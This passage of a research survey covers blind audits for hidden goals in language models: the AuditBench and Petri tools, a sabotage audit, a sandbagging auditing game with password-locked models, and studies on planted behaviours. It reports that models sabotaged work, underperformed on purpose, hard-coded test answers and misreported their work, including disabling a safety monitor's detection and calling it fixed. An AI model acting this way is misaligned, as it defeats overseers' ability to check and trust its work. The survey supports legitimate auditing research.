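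The hardest step was turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected results. One of the autoencoder's features for this model was about input and output formats in competitive programming, which is close to the right subject. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for hard-coded results. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

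The last problem matters most for a search without a prior guess. Recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the feature, and studies that report "the tool surfaced the right feature" usually measure the easier task. A stronger investigator should narrow the gap, but it would still have to choose among many possible behaviours that fit the evidence about equally well.

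### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

AuditBench contains no harmless models, so it can't measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm. The January 2026 audit by Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of that work. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, collected its answers, and trained on those answers with the instructions removed. One saboteur was blatant, and the other two learned from a model instructed to be subtle. In one transcript, a saboteur that had to fix a crashing safety monitor made the detection functions return empty lists, then reported the monitor fixed.

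The automated part of the audit used Petri, which generated about 2,100 conversations with each model from about 700 starting instructions, then produced a summary report and average scores. On its own, Petri identified only the blatant saboteur. The reports on the other two saboteurs contained no warning of sabotage, and these models' average scores looked like those of the harmless models.

In the human part of the test, the researcher Sam Bowman had two hours and the same transcripts. Bowman classified all five models correctly by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but Bowman also found explicit acts of sabotage by each of the three sabotaging models. Bowman put the chance that each of these was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and below 50% for the harmless models.

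The automated scores and summaries for individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it disappeared when the program averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which showed ordinary misbehaviour. Ranking features by their average activity has the same weakness. A score for bizarre behaviour in general proved useful. It doesn't presuppose any particular goal, so it suits an open-ended search better than a score for sabotage.

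The harmless models made the task harder, because both misbehaved more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Most notably, one gave a false report while acting as a monitor. But the saboteurs weren't hiding their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and that auditors would have to compare average performance across many tasks. Bowman also knew what to look for, because the audit tested whether a model was a saboteur and did not look for other goals the model might have.

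### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately made hard for its investigators. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do during a test. A red team made five models, and a blue team had to decide which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests.

The red team used password-locking as a stand-in for sandbagging. A locked model performs badly unless its input contains a particular signal, so the red team could prove that the ability was there. Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated it on most tests, but Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool description had the usual four-space indentation rather than two spaces.

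The other three models were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a bigger model. The blue team had an openly labelled copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, but was not allowed to work out which models the others came from.

To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each decoy, and give understandable evidence for every accusation. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes. In the second it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows the chance of sandbagging the team assigned to each model.

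| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, padded copy of the reference | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model of five in phase one and two of five in phase two, while coin-flipping would average two and a half. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme numbers. The most instructive mistake was Yew, which the team found suspicious when, for instance, it repeated commands that had already failed, although it behaved like the reference model the team trusted. The team expected a bigger model to do better and took Yew's weakness to be deliberate.

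The team gave little weight to some evidence that was better than its conclusions. Probes trained to separate honest statements from dishonest ones gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team could not reliably tell the two signals apart.

Training worked best. Fine-tuning on one correct solution raised Cedar's scores sharply, which is how the team caught it sandbagging. The same fine-tuning later raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it during the game. Because it also raised some harmless models' scores, such as Baobab's by 10 points on a test of graduate-level science questions, it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

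The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusals were prominent in both sandbagging models. But the most active feature in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests was for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it was not refusing anything. A blind investigator could easily have mistaken the unmodified model for a sandbagger because of this feature.

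In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models, which had no distracting habits. The difference suggests that harmless oddities can hinder detection as much as concealment does. Any network trained on a rich task has oddities, and nobody looking for an unknown goal knows in advance which ones matter.

### How well planted behaviours stand in for unintended goals

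The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations may make planted behaviours easier to find than real ones. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Is Different*, add that such training tends to make its subject too prominent, and that what the model learns tends to carry over less well to new contexts. When Slocum planted false facts in models, the models sometimes mentioned them in barely related conversations. After Slocum mixed ordinary text into the training data, the models still believed the facts but brought them up less readily.

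Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training recipe affects how easily a tool can find a planted behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models with about a billion parameters. They used seven recipes for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that every version showed the behaviour about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the behaviour would then come from how the model had learned it, not from how often the model showed it.

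Detection rates differed widely between training recipes. One recipe altered part of a model's original training data, so the behaviour arose during ordinary development rather than in a separate round of training afterwards. Activation oracles found the behaviour in those models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained versions. When new models with a different base were trained on conversations produced by the planted ones, the oracles' average fell to 16.3%. The recipe that made behaviours easiest to detect varied with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, so no simple correction would convert a score on planted models into a score on real ones.

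Their results also complicate the usual advice to dilute the planted data with ordinary text. Adding an equal amount of ordinary text made the behaviour clearly harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The weaker traces that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reported after dilution may therefore have come partly from models learning the behaviour less well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking directly whether a planted model's activations look natural, and training the model to meet that standard along with several others.

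*Would this change your answer?* offers the most direct comparison with unplanted behaviour. In it, interpretability tools that had helped in games with planted behaviours gave no benefit. A language model searched 30 responses to each of many prompts for anything unexpected, such as replacing a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. An agent then edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour went away. These experiments give known answers on behaviours nobody designed, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. But the tools were tested on predicting the effect of an edit, which is a different task from naming a goal, so their failure doesn't settle whether they could name one.

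There is also a case for using planted behaviours. Cloud and Slocum point out that leading companies' training is itself fairly narrow once a model has finished learning from web text, and that lessons from narrow fine-tuning can carry over when researchers understand a phenomenon well. If a model schemed against its developers, its goal might also be unusually prominent in its activations.

Planted behaviours can be harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, whereas a CoinRun agent does nothing to hide that it runs right. Cedar had learned directly when to underperform, so it did not need to reason about it where an auditor might notice. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* suggests that genuinely deceptive models would probably have to work out when to underperform on their own, which might make them easier to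 catch. It adds that such models might also adapt to resist an auditor.

Finding a planted behaviour shows that a method can work on models trained with one recipe. A failure is informative mainly when the behaviour was conspicuous and the model wasn't hiding it. No one knows which training recipe produces models most like those that acquire a proxy goal by accident, so AuditBench recommends testing every tool on models from several recipes.

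No published blind test appears to have used an agent trained only by reward. Marks and colleagues' model had gone through reinforcement learning, but only after being trained on documents about the flaws it would exploit. Szablewski and colleagues warn that behaviours learned through reinforcement learning may leave different traces, and they expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect. AuditBench's three best tools can't be applied to a game-playing agent, because it has no sentences to complete and no user to imitate.

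Such a test would not be hard to build. One team could pick at random which object always appears beside the reward, train several agents, and train others on levels without the coincidence as harmless models. A second team would get the networks and the level generator. The first team would know which coincidence it had created but not what each agent had learned from it, so it would have to find the answers by testing the agents on levels that break the coincidence. Brown and Young's 298 agents could supply a first set of answers.
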